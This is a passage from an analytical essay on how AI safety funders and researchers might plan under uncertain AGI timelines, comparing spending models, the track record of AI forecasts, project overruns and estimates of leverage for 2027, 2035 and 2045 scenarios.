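Baker and colleagues' energy study kept each team's beliefs separate, but the simulation averages over all its inputs, so it doesn't show how badly a rule does on any one timeline. The table of nine cases can partly fill this gap, because it compares each tailored schedule with a constant 4%, which is at the edge of the simulation's best range. With a 2030 median and medium difficulty, the tailored schedule does 39.3% better, so a funder who sticks to 4% gives up about 28% of what was achievable. With a 2050 median and a hard problem, the same funder gives up 1.5%.

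Spending a constant 4% therefore loses little if AGI is far off and the problem is hard. On a short timeline, it can lose slightly more than either planning mistake in Cook's comparison. The true losses may be larger, since Cook and Corlouer describe their gains as lower bounds. Cook warned that the simulation used few samples. The simulation also let the funder spend some of its money after a late warning that AGI was imminent, and without that option the best spending rates would probably be higher.

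### A model with much slower spending

Michael Dickens built a simpler model in which the funder spends far less each year. Once a decade, the funder decides how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. AGI's arrival date and the total amount of research needed each follow a log-normal distribution. If the funder has bought enough research by the time AGI arrives, its reward is the logarithm of its remaining money; otherwise, everyone dies and the reward is zero.

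| Median arrival | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | Up to about 3% a year |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

A tenfold error in the median can therefore determine whether the funder spends 5% a year or nothing for decades. The rate never goes above 5%, whereas Cook and Corlouer's funder spends 25–35% a year when the median is 8 years away.

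Much of the gap comes from the value each model gives leftover money. Cook and Corlouer's funder has no use for money after AGI, so its only reason to save is to do more safety work later. Dickens's funder wants to have money afterwards, so each dollar spent on safety has a cost even if AGI arrives tomorrow. An earlier draft of Dickens's model gave leftover money no value, and its funder spent a much larger share of its money each decade, sometimes all of it. Dickens changed the objective because it seemed trivial that a funder with nothing else worth buying should spend a lot on safety research.

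The right objective depends on how useful money will be after AGI. Cook has since guessed that it most likely won't be useful, which favours faster giving. Someone who expects to fund hospitals or schools in a world with friendly AGI has reason to hold more back. One reader of Dickens's essay suggested splitting the money in advance between AI safety and other causes, then spending each part at its own best rate.

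Dickens's use of a logarithm also makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice of monetary unit. Extinction is worth zero, and so is having one unit of money, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. Spending half of a $4 billion fund reduces the reward by 8% if the unit is a million dollars, but by 5% if the unit is a thousand dollars.

The two models also differ in how money turns into research. Dickens's funder can buy any amount of research at once at the same price, so waiting doesn't make the research more expensive. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a billion dollars spent in one year produces only a fifth as much research as the same sum spread over ten, before allowing for research going out of date. A funder that leaves the work until late therefore gets less research for its money. These diminishing returns also limit what extra money can do in any one year, and the best spending rate rose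 when Cook and Corlouer made the returns diminish less steeply. The steeply diminishing returns may therefore explain why their funder starts early, but not why it spends so much.

Cook and Corlouer found that slower growth in a funder's money lowered the best spending rate. With money growing at 20% a year, their funder can spend 18% and still have more at the end of the year than at the start. Dickens tried a 20% return for people instead of money, where each person can either do research or recruit others. With a median arrival date of 2050 and 1% of the necessary workforce at the start, the best plan was to only recruit until 2050.

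Cook and Corlouer's second model replaces money with capacity: skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. The funder uses up some of it on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. The best rate for such work is 5–10% a year if the median arrival date is 2030, and no more than about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050. These figures are close to Dickens's, although the objective is still only the chance that AGI goes well. For the same forecast, the first model can recommend spending 30% a year and the second 5–10%, but these rates aren't directly comparable because the second model counts training and some research as building capacity rather than using it up.

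### Inputs, errors and old figures

Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 inputs that the user can set. Cook chose the default values after thinking about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes for only five. The program doesn't always find the best spending schedule, so some of the published schedules may not be the best.

Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines, is that it leaves out research the funder doesn't pay for. If universities and AI companies would do most of this research anyway, the funder's schedule hardly matters. In the model, the funder also can't delay AGI, although some of the influence it buys might do so. The model also always includes another project worth funding, each less valuable than the last, whereas real funders run short of promising projects and of staff to assess them.

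One critic, who had modelled donors' spending as a game between funders, thought the approach broadly right for someone who controls the whole budget, but judged its errors large enough to make the numerical conclusions unreliable. One error concerns what Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm, a clear warning shortly before AGI arrives. They estimate that spending a tenth of the money during a six-month warning would increase U by 36%. Research spending has an exponent of 0.05 during the warning and 0.3 before it, which should make late spending less productive. If $100 million is entered in millions, as 100, late money produces 1.26 units of research a year and early money produces 3.98. If it is entered in billions, as 0.1, late money produces 0.89 and early money 0.50, so the ranking reverses. Cook replied that the main results assume no warning and use millions. But the Monte Carlo simulation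 allows for a warning, so its rates are more exposed to this problem.

Cook and Corlouer estimated that effective altruists had $32.3 billion as of October 2022, of which at least $4 billion was for AI risk. More than half of the total was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. In their sensitivity test, halving the starting money cuts U from 0.317 to 0.219, a loss of 31%, which is more than Cook's funder loses by planning for the wrong forecast.

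The table's dates are also out of date, because a 2030 median was eight years away in 2022 but is less than four years away in December 2026. If nothing else had changed, the 2030 column would now suit someone whose median is about 2034, and the table has no column for someone who still expects AGI in 2030.

### More recent models

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) models how much a whole society should spend. In most of the scenarios it considers, at least 1% of GDP a year is justified, even if future generations are given no weight. The model doesn't address how a funder should divide a fixed endowment between preparing for an early arrival and preparing for a late one.

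In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a single AI company during the last stretch of development, which takes 18 months at full speed and ends with AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. The company divides its computing power between improving its AI, making it safe and serving customers. Gan finds that safety work using computing power taken from customers' share should come early, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger for longer. In the main scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Gan also uses minimax regret to choose a fixed division of computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. Committing early does little harm in the cases tested, unless the safety work also makes the AI more capable.

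An error in the lead time does more damage in Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), in which a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than 12 months. That leaves 30 months in all. To keep the first promise, safety research must make the final system about 57 times less dangerous. At the estimated pace, this takes at least 17.2 months, even if the company devotes all its computing power to it. If research is more than about 1.7 times slower than estimated, no plan can keep both promises. The margin is smaller in practice because the company also needs computing power to develop the system. The estimated pace comes from the AI Futures Project's judgements about risk, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

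## How wrong timelines have been in practice

In the funder's original choice, the quick programme became the better one if the deadline estimate was about four times too long, or if the estimate of the slow programme's lead time was about 3.4 times too short. Those margins are comfortable only if real errors are usually smaller. Errors in lead times are fairly easy to check, because most projects eventually finish and anyone can compare the finishing date with the plan. Errors in AI deadlines are harder to check. People have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and by most definitions it hasn't arrived, so nobody knows how wrong most of those forecasts will turn out to be.

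### Early predictions of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when machines would match human cognitive performance. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single date, using the midpoint when a forecaster had given a range. Gaps of 50 years between the dates were common.

When forecasts disagree that much, some must be far off. If one person expects AI in 15 years and another in 65, their forecasts differ by a factor of 4.3. If AI arrives in 31 years, both are wrong by a factor of 2.1, the square root of 4.3. Any other date makes one of the errors larger.

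Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012. Someone who said in 1970 that AI was 20 years away would by now have waited 56 years, 2.8 times as long as predicted. That ratio is still growing unless AGI is already here, as a few people argue.

The best-known finding from the 95 predictions, that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, came from a misread spreadsheet. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the column that seemed to separate experts from non-experts recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, had predictions in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong reclassified the predictions. AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, other AI researchers in 27%, and all groups together in 36%. The data are sparse, but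 every group except the miscellaneous "others" still favoured that range.

The range of predicted dates has also moved later over time. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, compares those made before and after 2000 and finds that both put AI a similar number of years ahead. If forecasters keep predicting AI in 20 years for the next 40 years, and the last forecast is right, AI will arrive 60 years after the first forecast instead of 20.

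### How far forecasts have moved

More recent forecasts have moved the other way. The longest-running series comes from surveys of AI researchers on when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The wait should shorten from one survey to the next even if nobody changes their mind, because time has passed, so the table compares each new wait with the time that would have remained under the previous forecast.

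| Survey | Median date | Years ahead | Years left on the previous median | Revision factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | | |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 39 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 37 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 23 | 1.3 |

The 13-year jump between the 2022 and 2023 surveys shortened the expected wait by a factor of 1.5. (Portfolio gives the 2022 median as 2059, which makes the jump 12 years and the factor still 1.5.) Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years between the same two surveys, from 2164 to 2116. That shortened the expected wait from 141 years to 93, also a factor of 1.5.

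Part of the jump may be due to a change in who answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers, about four times as many as in 2022, from six publication venues instead of two. The 2024 survey again drew on six venues, so its factor of 1.3 is probably the cleaner measure of changing opinion. But only about 10% of those invited replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because they now publish less.

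The wording of the question has mattered more than any of these revisions. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, point out that the median forecast in the 2016 survey was 45 years for machines to outperform people at all tasks and 120 years at all jobs, a 2.7-fold difference, although the survey's designers had meant the two questions to be logically equivalent. In their own 2018 survey, with 164 complete responses, the median wait was 25 years for AI that could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and 50 years for 99%. A funder who takes a date from a survey should therefore check that the question is about the event that would end the programme's usefulness.

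The largest revision comes from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. According to Forethought, Metaculus's estimate of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. By then the old forecast had about 45 years left, compared with 5 in the new one, so the revision factor is about nine.

Even that would barely have changed the funder's choice. If the deadline is exponentially distributed with a median of 50 years, the slow programme beats the quick one by 2.61 to 0.97. Shortening the median to 5 years only makes them equal.

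A ninefold revision shows that the forecast was unstable, not that it was wrong by a factor of nine. We will know which version was closer only when AGI arrives. If people read the two Metaculus figures as dates, the square-root rule implies that at least one is wrong by a factor of at least three. For the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the minimum error is only a factor of 1.2. A large revision isn't always a fault, since a forecaster who learns something important should revise the forecast.

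Forecasts can also move back and forth within a couple of years. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, built its scenario around 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that at the end of that year the group moved its milestones about three years later, and Kokotajlo named "around 2030". In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described their timelines as slightly shorter. By November, the whole team expected 2027 again.

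The latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), estimates when an AI will be so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. The forecasters moved that date mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large had a chance of under 4% even in the forecasters' most aggressive model.

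Eli Lifland's own median moved from about 2030 to 2027. This three-year shift was smaller than the 13-year jump in the surveys, but it cut the expected wait by a factor of roughly four to six because so little time was left. As a deadline gets closer, a revision of the same number of years changes the remaining time by a larger factor, and a programme with three years still to run can lose most of its chance of finishing in time.

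### Forecasts that have come due

Some AI forecasts have reached their dates or been overtaken by events, so their errors can be measured. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main exception. Developments they expected within six months tended to take 6 to 18 months, so their timelines were too short by a factor of up to three.

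Todd and other forecasters often predicted what the score would be on a set date, not when a particular score would be reached, but some of the results also show how far off the forecasts were in time. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test, and the Millennium Prize problems are famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Todd made the first three forecasts in the table, and the last is the median from the December 2024 survey of AI researchers.

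| Milestone | Forecast made | Expected | What happened | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath | August 2025 | End of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 | At least 4 |
| 97% on FrontierMath | August 2025 | 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | About 4 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro | August 2025 | End of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | At least 4 |
| AI solves something like a Millennium Prize problem | December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 | About 17 |

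In all four cases the forecast was too late, and Todd had expected faster progress on the two benchmarks than most of the panel did. Todd blames two mistakes. The first was expecting a pace halfway between the slower progress before 2024 and the faster progress since. The second was treating a rise from 10% to 12% as the natural continuation of a rise from 2% to 4%, when a steady exponential trend would go from 10% to 20%.

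These errors are large enough to change the funder's choice, but the four rows are not independent evidence. Three concern mathematics, and all four milestones benefited from the same acceleration, so a forecaster who missed it would miss every milestone that depended on it. Todd did better elsewhere, and three of five formal forecasts fell inside the stated intervals. One of these was for the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Most forecasters had expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours. Most people were also right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

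Another group of forecasters did well on FrontierMath, the benchmark Todd got wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Their largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they forecast 62% and the result was 82%. So whether "almost everyone" underestimated AI depends partly on the forecasters and the year.

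An aggressive forecast also held up fairly well. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, events up to the summer of 2026 had moved at 70–90% of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario, so the scenario was too early by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4. A funder who planned around it would have been more accurate about capabilities than one who followed the superforecasters.

Forecasts about what AI will do to an occupation have been wrong in the other direction. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Ten years later there are still plenty of radiologists, so his timeline was too short by at least a factor of two. Hinton now calls the prediction "way early", according to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). Hospitals did more scans because readings became cheaper, and Hinton had based his idea of the job on one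 former student who only interpreted scans. AI did learn to read scans, and regulators have approved about a hundred systems that do so. A research programme that must finish before AI gains a capability can therefore have much less time than one that must finish before that capability affects society.

### The spread at the end of 2026

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, debated their forecasts in late November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Erdil has also changed his forecast, having earlier given 2045 for the automation of all remote work. Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's essay, has a median of 2038 for transformative AI.

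Measured from the end of 2026, Kokotajlo's wait is about one year and Erdil's about 14. The dates don't refer to quite the same event, since full automation requires more than a very capable AI, and Erdil's date is the middle of a wide distribution. If they did refer to the same event, at least one would be wrong by a factor of at least 3.7.

The two are much closer on the probability of an early deadline. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. The funder's slow programme was worth backing if the chance of an early deadline was no more than two-thirds. Someone who puts that chance at 20% and someone who puts it at 60% could therefore both back a programme with the same payoffs that finishes at the end of 2028, even though their median timelines might be more than a decade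 apart.

The blogger thezvi has not moved as far as Kokotajlo's group. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in that year as the baseline. On this view, a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback for a later date. Few programmes could avoid both faults alone, but a funder with several might.

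### Weapons, dams and a fusion reactor

Lead-time estimates have been studied for longer. In a 1959 RAND paper, *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, Andrew Marshall and William Meckling compared early estimates with later ones for American aircraft and missiles, including the production costs of 22 of them. The early estimates were strongly optimistic, and they were worse for projects that attempted more ambitious technical advances.

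Peck and Scherer, in *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1962), compared predicted and actual costs and schedules for 12 weapons programmes. On average, development cost 3.2 times as much as predicted but took only 1.36 times as long. Governments in a hurry can spend extra money to protect a schedule, but a research team with a fixed budget usually can't, so its delays may be longer.

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg has collected similar data on large civilian projects. *Should We Build More Large Dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) covers 245 dams in 65 countries. Eight in ten finished late. The average dam took 44% longer than planned and the median one 27% longer, so a minority with very long delays pulled up the average. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) also found a minority of extreme overruns among 1,471 computing projects. The average cost overrun was 27%, but about one in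 six projects had overruns averaging 200% on cost and almost 70% on schedule.

ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, is closer to a research programme, and its timelines have been worse. The table lists the successive dates its planners set for starting operation.

| Year of the schedule | First operation | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 |
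| 2016 | 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 |

For 18 years, the start of ITER's operation stayed nine or ten years away. The first schedule estimated ten years, and twenty have now passed, so it is already wrong by a factor of two. The factor will be 2.8 if the latest date holds. This comparison is a little unfair, because the 2024 plan replaced a brief early test with a later start on a more complete machine. Between the last two schedules, the date for running on deuterium and tritium, the fuel a power station would use, slipped only from 2035 to 2039. In a search of uncertain difficulty, delays might make the remaining work look harder. A funder who wants to know whether ITER's delays do so should therefore look at the later milestone as well as the first.

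### The planning fallacy

People underestimate how long their own work will take even when they know that similar work has usually run late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In the best-known experiment, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, 1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their final-year theses.

| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
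| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Realistic prediction | 33.9 |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

The students took 1.6 times as long as they had predicted, and only about 30% finished by their predicted date. On average, they also took longer than their own worst-case estimate. A team's pessimistic estimate may therefore not be a safe upper limit for a funder to plan around.

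The sample is small, and a thesis weeks from completion involves far less uncertainty than a ten-year programme. But the ratio is similar to those for weapons and dams, which suggests that the bias doesn't depend on politics or the scale of the project. It seems to depend on who makes the estimate, as Armstrong and Sotala cite the same experiments for the view that managers are often quite good at estimating the length of projects they aren't directly involved in.

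They also distinguish "grind" from "insight". People can predict reasonably well how long a large amount of known work will take, because they have seen similar work before, but they have little basis for predicting when someone will have a new idea. Dams are mostly grind, so their overrun of 44% is probably too low an estimate for programmes that still need a new idea. The idea may also come far sooner than predicted, as it did for the mathematics problem that researchers had not expected to be solved until 2054.

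### Reference-class forecasting

The usual remedy for the planning fallacy is reference-class forecasting, in which planners look at similar finished projects instead of the details of their own. They work out how far each one overran and adjust the new estimate accordingly. If 80% of the earlier projects took no more than 1.6 times as long as planned, a planner who wants an 80% chance of finishing on time would extend a ten-year estimate to 16 years.

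Daniel Kahneman, who helped develop the idea, liked to illustrate it with one of his own failures. His team was writing a school curriculum and expected to need about two more years. He asked a colleague how similar teams had fared. The colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team carried on and finished eight years later.

HM Treasury advises lengthening estimates at the outset, which is a form of this method, and has published percentages for several types of public project. For equipment and development projects, the closest type to research, its guidance on optimism bias suggests adding up to 54% to the duration. That would lengthen the slow programme from 10 years to 15.4. If the median deadline is 20 years away, this is still well below the 33.7 years the slow programme would have to take before the quick one became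 better.

Such corrections matter more when the deadline is close. With a median deadline of 7 years, the slow programme is worth 1.11 if it takes ten years, compared with 0.82 for the quick one. If the slow programme overruns by 36%, as the weapons Peck and Scherer studied did, its value falls to 0.78, below the quick programme's. But if the quick programme overruns by the same proportion, its value falls to 0.76, and the slow one is slightly ahead again. A funder who corrects only the longer estimate will therefore be biased against slow programmes.

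Some evidence suggests that the method helps. In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues had students recall how earlier assignments had gone and then explain how that experience applied to the present one, and the optimism disappeared. Recalling the past without connecting it to the task had much less effect. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) tested the method on data from real projects and found that it predicted both cost and duration better than simulation and another standard technique.

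Reference class forecasting can still produce estimates that are far too low. In 2004, consultants applied it to a planned tram line in Edinburgh and raised the estimate from £320 million to £400 million, which was supposed to give an 80% chance of staying within budget. The city spent £776 million on a shorter line and opened it three years late. One case can't refute an 80% estimate, but it shows that costs can far exceed the budget in the remaining 20% of cases.

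In research, nobody can be sure which past projects resemble an attempt to do something new, and a team that dislikes the estimate from one comparison can look for a more favourable one. Records of overruns also tend to leave out projects that never finished. If Kahneman's colleague had mentioned only the successful teams, he would have given a fair idea of the delay but hidden a 40% chance of never finishing.

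### Which way the errors run

Estimates of lead time are usually too short. Weapons, dams and theses take on average about 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as estimated, and a minority take much longer. An error of threefold or more is realistic for an ambitious project but not typical. The record may exaggerate the bias, though, since it omits projects that people never started because they expected them to take too long.

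The failed AI predictions of the last century were too early, while most recent forecasts of what AI can do have been too late, sometimes by a factor of four or more. Slow programmes are most at risk when a funder overestimates the time until the deadline and underestimates how long the programme will take. If the funder's ten-year programme really takes 15 years, the quick programme becomes the better choice once the deadline estimate is too long by a factor of 2.4, rather than four.

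Famous cases can mislead readers about how common large errors are. Each year's State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions, which the next year's report grades. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers five of the most prominent public predictions, of which only one succeeded. The four failures, including Hinton's forecast about radiologists, all predicted that AI would do something sooner than it did. A reader who knew only these five would conclude that people constantly expect too much of AI, but Todd found that most people expected too little over the same period.

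The same selection affects the early history. AI Impacts found that people who volunteer a date in public tend to name one about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. The dataset's six predictions from before 1980 all put AI less than 30 years ahead. But when Donald Michie polled 63 people at a London lecture series in 1972, most expected it to take 50 years or more. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* treats his survey as substantial evidence that researchers of the time were not unusually optimistic. Michie offered no options between 20 and 50 years, so the answers are coarse. Still, if human-level AI arrives in 2030, a 50-year forecast from 1972 will have been wrong by a factor of less than 1.2.

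## Practitioners' estimates for short, medium and long AI timelines

People who work on AI safety have to choose what to do before forecasters agree on when advanced AI will arrive. Some of them have estimated whether their work would achieve the most if it arrived within a couple of years, in about ten years, or in about twenty. These estimates are judgements, and they have no track record like the one for dams and old forecasts.

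The most detailed comparison is a research note that Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor wrote for Forethought in January 2026. It considers three scenarios, in which AI becomes able to do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, the world is much like today's, and one of the current leading American companies very likely develops this AI. In the 2035 scenario, China has a substantial chance of being ahead, and in the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. MacAskill and Taylor set aside how likely each date is and compare only the leverage, or expected impact, that people would have in each scenario.

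### Two kinds of impact

A person can help in two ways. They can lower the chance that AI systems take control from humanity, or they can improve the future that follows if humanity keeps control, for example by making it harder for a small group to stage a coup with AI's help. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of the note, writes the total gain as

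ΔEV = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

P is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and K is the value of the future if there is no takeover, on a scale where a takeover scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1. The letter b marks P and K without the action, and x marks them with it. The first term is the takeover impact, and the second is the trajectory impact.

If an action raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 80% to 81%, the gain is 0.0021 when a future without takeover is worth 0.21, and 0.0027 when it is worth 0.27. A researcher who asks only where they can cut the risk most therefore ignores how much the future is worth if takeover is avoided.

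### The estimates

MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the value of a future without takeover by multiplying four probabilities. Each is conditional on everything in the rows above it having gone well.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
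| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Extreme concentration means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Values are good enough if careful reflection would lead the people who hold them to a near-best future. The fourth row covers people who fix their views too early or fail to strike bargains with those who want something else.

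For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over everyone else, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does. China has a 10% chance of such a lead, with about a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if it gets one. The combined risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves Taylor's first figure, a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes. For 2045, Taylor lowers the American coup risk to 7% but raises China's chance of a decisive lead to 50%, and the two changes roughly cancel out.

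Taylor's four figures for 2027 multiply to 0.21, which matches the published total. For 2045, Taylor's figures multiply to 0.157 and MacAskill's to 0.042, both slightly different from their published totals.

MacAskill's estimates of the future's value are between a third and a fifth of Taylor's, mostly because of the row on values. This doesn't affect which date to work towards, because that choice depends on the ratio between the estimates for different dates, and MacAskill's and Taylor's ratios are much closer.

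### The break-even point

On Taylor's figures, the future is worth 0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29 times as much if AI arrives in 2035 as if it arrives in 2027. Leaving probabilities aside, someone trying to prevent a takeover therefore does better to focus on 2027 if they can cut the risk by at least 29% more in that scenario. On MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 54%. The published figures for preferring 2045 to 2035 are 93% for Taylor and 58% for MacAskill. Correcting the products changes these to 75% and 62%.

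Nearly all the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two probabilities in the table. If those were the same for both dates, the break-even points would drop to 4% and 6%. Taylor calls the numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the last one.

MacAskill and Taylor say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They think the method is more important than the numbers. They initially thought the future would probably be best if AI came late, but changed their minds after considering how much more likely a late arrival makes Chinese dominance.

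A reversal would change fewer decisions than it might seem. If the 2027 future were worth 1.29 times the 2035 one, instead of the other way round, people should focus on 2027 unless the risk reduction they could achieve there was at least 22% smaller than in 2035. Someone who expects to reduce risk twice as much in one scenario as in the other should focus on the same scenario either way.

The probabilities of the scenarios matter more. Including them means multiplying the ratio of values by the ratio of probabilities. The table shows how many times as much risk a person must be able to cut in the 2027 scenario for that scenario to be the better focus. The probabilities are invented, and the remaining probability in each distribution falls on other dates.

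| Chance of 2027 scenario | Chance of 2035 scenario | Break-even on Taylor's values | Break-even on MacAskill's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 35% | 35% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 40% | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 40% | 5.1 | 6.2 |

A researcher who could cut the risk by twice as much in 2027 as in 2035 should focus on 2027 in the first two rows and on 2035 in the other two. The break-even point quadruples between the first row and the third, whereas switching from Taylor's values to MacAskill's raises it by only a fifth. Kokotajlo and Erdil differ on the chance of very early superintelligence about as widely as the first and third rows do, so their disagreement could change which date the researcher should choose.

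The 2027 scenario was almost two years away when MacAskill and Taylor wrote. In December 2026 it is about one year away, so the funder's quick two-year programme would now finish too late for it.

### Different advice for researchers and funders

MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work on preventing takeover immediately should focus on short timelines. If AI arrives soon, skilled people will be scarcer than money, because nobody can train many new researchers in a year or two. Those already in place could plausibly cut the risk by 30–50% more than they could in 2035.

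MacAskill and Taylor advise funders, by contrast, to focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry. Later arrival probably also means slower progress once AI can do AI research. That could leave a period in which AI systems are as capable as people and still under control, and funders could run as many of them as they can pay for, without recruiting or training them.

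Growth strengthens the case for funders to wait. The note suggests that the resources of effective altruists might keep growing by 10–25% a year, as they have in the past. Over the eight years from 2027 to 2035, that would multiply them by 2.1 to 6. If risk falls in proportion to spending, a dollar spent on the 2027 scenario must cut the risk by roughly 3 to 9 times as much as a dollar spent in 2035 to be equally worthwhile. This calculation exaggerates the advantage of waiting, because other people will probably be spending more by 2035 and the best opportunities may have gone.

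MacAskill and Taylor give different advice to people trying to improve the future after a successful transition, tentatively recommending that they focus on the later date. This work only matters if humanity avoids a takeover, which both think is more likely if AI arrives late. They can't tell whether the work would achieve more or less per person in 2045, since people would understand the problems better but have less influence over whoever was building AI.

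A survey of 59 people at a February 2026 meeting of AI safety leaders found a similar pattern. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards fewer. The organisers invited people who already worked on these risks, so the survey only covers opinion within that group.

### Is there time for a five-year project?

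Toby Ord thinks people working on AI risk are probably too reluctant to start slow projects. In the Forethought essay that gave the earlier book example, he guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they take AI timelines into account.

The book has a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late, so it is still the better choice if it would be at least 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as good as the best quick alternative when finished in time. Ord's forecast implies a roughly 43% chance that transformative AI arrives within ten years, so a ten-year project must be about 1.75 times as good.

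Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Forethought's essay, argued that most people should focus on short timelines anyway. He put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at about 50%. If that is the deadline, a five-year project must be twice as good as the quick alternative. Greenblatt's chance of an early deadline is 2.5 times Ord's, but the project only has to be 1.6 times as good as it would under Ord's estimate.

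Ord cautions that fewer people work on AI safety now than will do so later, which makes work done now more valuable. He says that in some cases this effect is larger than that of the chance of finishing too late, but he gives no figure for it. Suppose the field grows by 10% or 25% a year, and one person's contribution is worth less in proportion to the size of the field. Work done now is then worth 1.6 or 3.1 times as much as the same work in five years. The table shows how many times as good as the quick alternative a five-year project must be.

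| Growth of the field | 20% chance of being too late | 50% chance of being too late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 10% a year | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 25% a year | 3.8 | 6.1 |

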